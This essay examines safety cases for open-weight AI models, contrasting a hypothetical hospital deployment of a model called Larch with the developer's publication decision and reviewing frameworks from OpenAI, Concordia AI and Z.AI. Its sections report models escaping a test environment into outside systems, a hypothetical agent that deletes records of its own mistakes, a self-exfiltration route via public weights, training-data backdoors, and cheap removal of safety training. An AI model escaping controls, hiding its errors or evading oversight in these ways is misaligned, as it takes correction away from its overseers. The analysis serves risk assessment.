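OpenAI took up the idea after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into Hugging Face's systems. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into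 OpenAI's own process, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

Most AI safety cases draw on three arguments. The first is that the model can't do the harm in question, even when someone tries hard to make it (an inability argument). The second is that the model could do the harm, but refusal training, filters or isolation will prevent it (a safeguards argument). The third is that the developer will notice dangerous use and step in (a monitoring argument).

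In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), three researchers at the University of York, say they think AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. They object that in many of these cases, the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and concludes that it is safe to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made decisions throughout its development that lowered the chance of a crash, and that getting through its tests without crashing is only one part of the evidence. A proper case starts before the design is settled and continues until the system goes out of service.

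They also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template puts evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects what we know to the claim we are investigating. Without that rule, a model's failure in 50 hacking exercises proves little. Someone has to explain why the exercises resemble real networks, and why the testers could not have got the model to perform better.

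Feakins and colleagues give their own example, whose goal is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides harmful intentions behind compliant answers. For each hazard, the developer must show controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This outline is sounder than a list of test scores, although its evidence comes from published research and not from any one model. OpenAI's September guidelines meet part of the criticism, since they apply to training. But the demand for controls until the system goes out of service is a serious problem for open weights, because no one can take a published model out of service.

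### A hospital with one fixed copy

Imagine that a company publishes Larch, an open-weight language model, and a hospital downloads it to draft discharge letters. Larch drafts each letter to the patient's family doctor from the patient's notes, and a hospital doctor corrects and signs it. The main hazard is that a letter gives the wrong dose or leaves out an allergy, and the family doctor acts on it.

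The hospital claims that letters written this way contain dangerous errors no more often than letters its doctors write alone. Lee and colleagues note that AI systems often have to be compared with people or older systems whose safety nobody certified, so the hospital first has to measure its doctors' error rate. Suppose it discharges 20,000 patients a year, and an audit finds 20 dangerous errors per year in the doctors' letters.

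The hospital then runs Larch on 3,000 past cases and finds six drafts with dangerous errors. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 12 in 3,000, or 80 a year. The target is 20, so the hospital adds a program that compares the medicines, doses and allergies in each letter with the patient's record. In tests the program catches 70% of the dangerous errors, which leaves 24 a year. The doctors who sign the letters have to catch one in six of those to meet the target.

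| Hospital's claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The copy in use is the one the hospital tested | Fingerprint of the file, no automatic updates | Supported |
| Larch can only return a draft | Isolated server with no access to prescribing | Supported |
| Drafts for patients like those in the test contain at most 80 dangerous errors a year | Test on 3,000 past cases | Supported |
| The checking program catches 70% of them | Tests with known errors | Supported |
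| Staff use Larch only for such patients | Access limited to the tested wards | Depends on assumptions of use |
| Doctors catch at least one in six of the remaining errors | Training and spot checks | Depends on assumptions of use |
| The hospital can stop using Larch at any time | Doctors can write the letters themselves | Supported |
| Nobody hid a fault in Larch during training | The developer did not publish the training data | Unavailable |

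The hospital can check both assumptions. It controls which wards have access, and it can plant errors in practice letters to see whether doctors notice them. The planted errors should be the kind the program misses, because those may also be the hardest for a tired doctor to spot. If the doctors catch fewer than one in six, the case fails and the hospital has to improve the program or stop.

The missing claim about hidden faults is a weakness. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour with a particular phrase. The 3,000 test cases would not reveal such a fault unless one of them contained the phrase. However, the hospital has limited what a hidden fault could do, since Larch can't send or prescribe anything and two checks follow each draft.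 The medical software standard treats software of unknown provenance in much the same way.

Open weights even make one part of the case easier. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier can change a proprietary model without notice, so companies that build on it may find that the version they assessed no longer exists. Larch's developer can't change the hospital's copy. A government order to the developer can't switch it off overnight either, the way one did for users of Anthropic's models in June. However, the hospital must find out about faults for itself and rerun its tests before it installs a corrected version.

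The hospital's assurance case therefore resembles that of a robot maker who builds on Linux. Larch's developer doesn't have to take part, because the hospital defines the use, collects the evidence and is responsible for the result. The case also specifies a function in a particular system, a detail Ladkin found missing from the claims about CTRL OS.

### The same weights for everyone

Larch's developer has to make a different case before it publishes the weights. It might claim that nobody who downloads Larch, however they change it, will get serious help with making a biological weapon. A full case would cover other hazards too. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but that definition would leave out a harm that is already happening. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the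 most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

This example assumes that the developer has been unusually careful. It removed dangerous biology from the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* did, and attacked its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

| Developer's claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The published file is the one the developer tested | Fingerprint of the file | Supported |
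| Larch refuses dangerous requests | Tests of the unaltered model | Depends on assumptions of use |
| Larch lacks specialised knowledge of biological weapons | Data filtering and attacks up to a stated budget | Supported for those attacks |
| Larch can't work with dangerous texts that a user supplies | Filtered models have answered from supplied texts | Unavailable |
| People who fine-tune Larch repeat the safety tests | Instructions in the documentation | Depends on assumptions of use |
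| An altered Larch will remain too weak as attack methods improve | Nobody can test future methods | Unavailable |
| The developer will notice misuse and stop it | The developer can't see private copies | Unavailable |
| A correction will reach every copy | Each user decides whether to install it | Unavailable |

Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer use the monitoring argument. The safeguards argument covers only people who leave the safeguards in place, so the developer has to rely mainly on the inability argument.

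An inability argument can be good enough for a weak model. On the earlier test, where a score of 80 means serious help for novices, Larch scores 50 as released and 62 after the developer's own harmful training. The developer allows 6 points for attackers who find a better method, and 4 points a year for improvements in tools and training. If every allowance is right, Larch would reach 80 in three years, and the developer can defend publication until then.

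In other industries, when a safety case is about to expire, the developer produces new evidence, modifies the product or withdraws it. Larch's developer can produce new evidence, but if the results are bad, it can't modify or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. The developer should therefore publish only if the claim will hold for as long as people might want to use Larch for harm, which could be much longer than three years. Newer models may make Larch irrelevant before then without making it safe.

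### Honest integrators and malicious users

Both tables contain claims that depend on assumptions about how the model is used, and these claims are much stronger in the hospital's case. If the hospital tested Larch only on letters for adults but lets it write letters for children, its own patients may suffer and it may have to pay compensation, so it has a reason to keep to the assumption. It also has the means to do so and the records to show an assessor that it did.

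A person who wants help with a weapon has no reason to keep to an assumption that Larch's refusal training stays in place. They would download the model to remove that training, which costs little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200.

High compliance would not solve the problem. If 990 of the 1,000 hospitals using Larch keep the assumptions, the harm from the other ten stays roughly in proportion to their number. But if a million people download Larch and just one of them strips its safeguards and posts the result online, everyone who wants an unrestricted model can download it, without any skill in fine-tuning.

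Many users fall between the hospital and the attacker. A small company might fine-tune Larch on its customer emails and accidentally weaken the refusals. Clear instructions to repeat the safety tests could prevent harm in such cases. Assumptions of use are therefore worth publishing with any open-weight model, but the developer should count them as protection against accidents and give them no weight in a claim about deliberate misuse.

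### Controls that need a developer

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, published guidance for this situation, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It starts from an earlier framework for AI models in general and identifies the measures that work only while the developer controls the model, such as checking customers' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, monitoring how people use it and rolling back a bad release.

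OpenAI's November document describes many measures of this kind. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI monitors all use of its frontier models inside the company and can stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. After public release, its investigators look for patterns of misuse across several accounts. Larch's developer could do all this until it published the weights, but it could not do any of it for downloaded copies.

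Tse and colleagues move most of the effort to the time before release. They want developers to judge the risk along four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where the model runs and who oversees it. Larch might run on the hospital's isolated server or on a laptop that nobody monitors.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and also count faults in the model itself.
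- **Enabling capability:** the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights, not what the released model will do when asked.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can prevent or absorb the harm, for instance because companies that make DNA to order screen what their customers ask for.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Publication makes the environment less predictable and adds threat sources, so an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed one. In the Larch example, serious help begins at 80, but the developer would have to set the released model's limit well below that to leave room for harmful training and later improvements.

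Tse and colleagues give no method for calculating this margin and recommend a holistic judgement. That is understandable while researchers can't agree on how to measure tamper resistance, but two developers could follow the guidance faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model. A SIL at least comes with a permitted rate of failure. The fourth dimension is also difficult to apply, because a model can be acceptable only in well-prepared societies, yet published weights reach every country at once. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country.

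The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. Developers may publish a green model in full, but only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after other people remove its safeguards. For a yellow model, they should consider a staged release, access for approved researchers only, or an online service while they evaluate whether to publish the weights. A red model stays unpublished until a new evaluation clears it. Most of the options for a yellow model involve not publishing the weights yet, which shows that little can replace the developer's control.

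Z.AI has used such stages itself. It first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled settings, then offered broader access online, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The company had a commercial interest in guidance that permits open release, so it deserves credit for guidance that would also have held some releases back. However, the account of GLM-5.3 comes from Z.AI's own statement and does not specify which results would have stopped publication.

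One recommendation is too lenient. It would require only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry for releases well below the capability of the best closed models. But these releases may still be dangerous, and as the best closed models improve, increasingly capable models will qualify for the lighter treatment. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review their thresholds periodically to catch small risks that add up. It would be safer to reserve the lighter treatment for models below a fixed level of dangerous capability.

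After release, much of the work passes to other organisations. Platforms that distribute models could check who downloads them and monitor the altered versions that people upload. Developers could put hidden marks in the weights to help investigators trace copies, and share warnings with each other. They could also study how people abuse similar closed models, since people with private copies of Larch are probably trying the same things. Tse and colleagues concede that these signals don't restore the developer's ability to see what users do. If a published model turns out to be red, they can only call for responses across the wider ecosystem. They also leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harm.

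### Leaving out loss of control

The framework's list of risks covers misuse and accidents but omits loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't readily correct or stop it. Tse and colleagues say they left it out because there is no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes the risk worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

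This has some merit. The best-documented incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, involved models inside a closed developer. Such companies have the most capable models and often give them wide access to internal systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some models deployed only inside the company, because they might circumvent oversight. By contrast, each copy of an open-weight model usually has an operator who can switch it off, as the hospital can.

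But the framework's dimensions suggest the opposite. The framework covers faults in the model as a threat source and oversight as part of the deployment environment. Suppose that after a year of use, researchers discover that Larch sometimes deletes records of its own mistakes when it works as an agent. If Larch were a closed service, its developer could suspend it for everyone that day, but because its weights are open, every operator has to hear the warning and act on it. The harm would probably last longer as a result, even though the model's tendency is the same.

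To keep running outside its developer's control, a closed model would have to get past the company's security, steal its own weights and find a computer to run them on. An agent running on Larch could download the weights from a public website, so it would only have to find the computer. Publishing the weights therefore removes an obstacle, whether or not anyone has seen a model do this.

The lack of evidence is also a weak reason, because open release makes such evidence hard to collect. Tse and colleagues themselves stress that developers can't observe how people use downloaded models. An operator whose copy misbehaves has no duty to tell the developer, and may not realise what happened.

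The omission is also inconsistent with other parts of the framework. Developers are asked to disclose how they monitor a model's reasoning, because of the risk of deceptive alignment. The framework also keeps the earlier document's loss-of-control "red lines", and a model that crosses one must not be released. But a developer that follows the list of risks might never run the tests that would show whether its model had crossed a red line.

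The omission is defensible in a summary of research comparing open and closed release. A safety case should not copy it, because it must cover every serious hazard of the release, including those that a closed release would share. The isolated server in the hospital supports a claim that Larch can't do much even if it behaves unexpectedly. A safety case for publication can't include that claim, since other operators may connect Larch to the internet and leave it to work alone.

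### Do closed models have better cases?

Supporters of open weights can object that this holds Larch to a standard that closed models don't meet either. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* admits that in July the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. On 20 September another of its research models reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network settings. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but according to 日本時事新聞 the job ran for another two and a half hours after staff began investigating. Bengio and colleagues also report that skilled attackers given ten attempts can still bypass the safeguards on public models about half the time.

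A closed developer can also reduce an attacker's chance of success by closing accounts. The last figure, a one-in-two chance of success over ten attempts, means that each attempt succeeds about 7% of the time if the attempts are independent. Over 50 attempts, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company detects one failed attempt in five and closes the account, the attacker has only about a one-in-four chance of succeeding before losing it. A determined attacker can open another account, but each one takes time and may leave traces. Someone with a private copy of Larch can keep trying at no risk, or simply remove the safeguard.

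The objection is right that no AI developer has yet shown a safety case as solid as those for aircraft, and regulators should not demand one from open developers alone. But Larch's safety case is still missing claims. When OpenAI's controls failed, the company stopped training for eleven days and added new barriers. Unlike a closed developer, which can repair a bad safety case while people are using the model, an open developer has to get it right before publication.

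### Can outsiders check the evidence?

Openness has a clearer advantage for checking a developer's claims. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on Larch, study its internals or try to strip its safeguards with the tools a real attacker would use. If the developer overstated Larch's resistance to tampering, a university group could find out within weeks and say so publicly.

Outsiders need the company's permission to examine a closed model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce now examine its models from inside the company. They can see internal material, such as monitoring records, that would never accompany an open-weight release. But OpenAI agrees the scope of their work with them and can redact confidential information from their reports.

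Outside checks improve the evidence for claims that the developer could make anyway, such as what Larch can do after a given amount of harmful training. They don't enable the developer to monitor the model's use or withdraw it. Checks that start when the weights are released also come too late to affect the release decision. The developer can get most of the benefit by giving independent testers the weights and the draft safety case several months before release, and promising to publish their findings whatever they are.

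### Could restriction make things worse?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues at length for a third objection, that keeping weights private may reduce safety. If people can't get a capable model openly, some will use unapproved tools, foreign services or smuggled chips, where nobody can check what they do. The paper cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. It also points out that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A hospital outside those countries might have to send its patients' notes abroad to use a closed model, or do without.

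The evidence for displacement is indirect. The survey concerns employees who used public chatbots against company rules, and the smuggling cases concern chips. Neither shows that people denied a model's weights went on to do something more dangerous. The argument is strongest for ordinary users such as the hospital, who lose a lot from a restriction and are not the threat it is meant to address. It is weaker for someone who wants a biological weapon, because withholding the model hinders that person unless an equally capable one is available elsewhere.

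Toh and Jain take the opposite side but would still allow open weights for some models. They propose three tiers of access. Models for learning would have open weights, and models for research would be open or gated depending on their capability. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations, through services that can monitor, correct and withdraw them. They argue that publishing the weights of such a model gives up every means of intervening later.

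Both sides could therefore accept publication of a model like Larch while its inability argument holds with a wide margin. They disagree about the most capable models, where the decision to publish depends partly on what other developers do. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, keeping Larch private delays the danger by six months at most. The delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it to, for example, repair software or improve the screening of DNA orders. But a single developer can't promise more than a delay, and a lasting restriction would need the agreement of every country whose companies can train such models.
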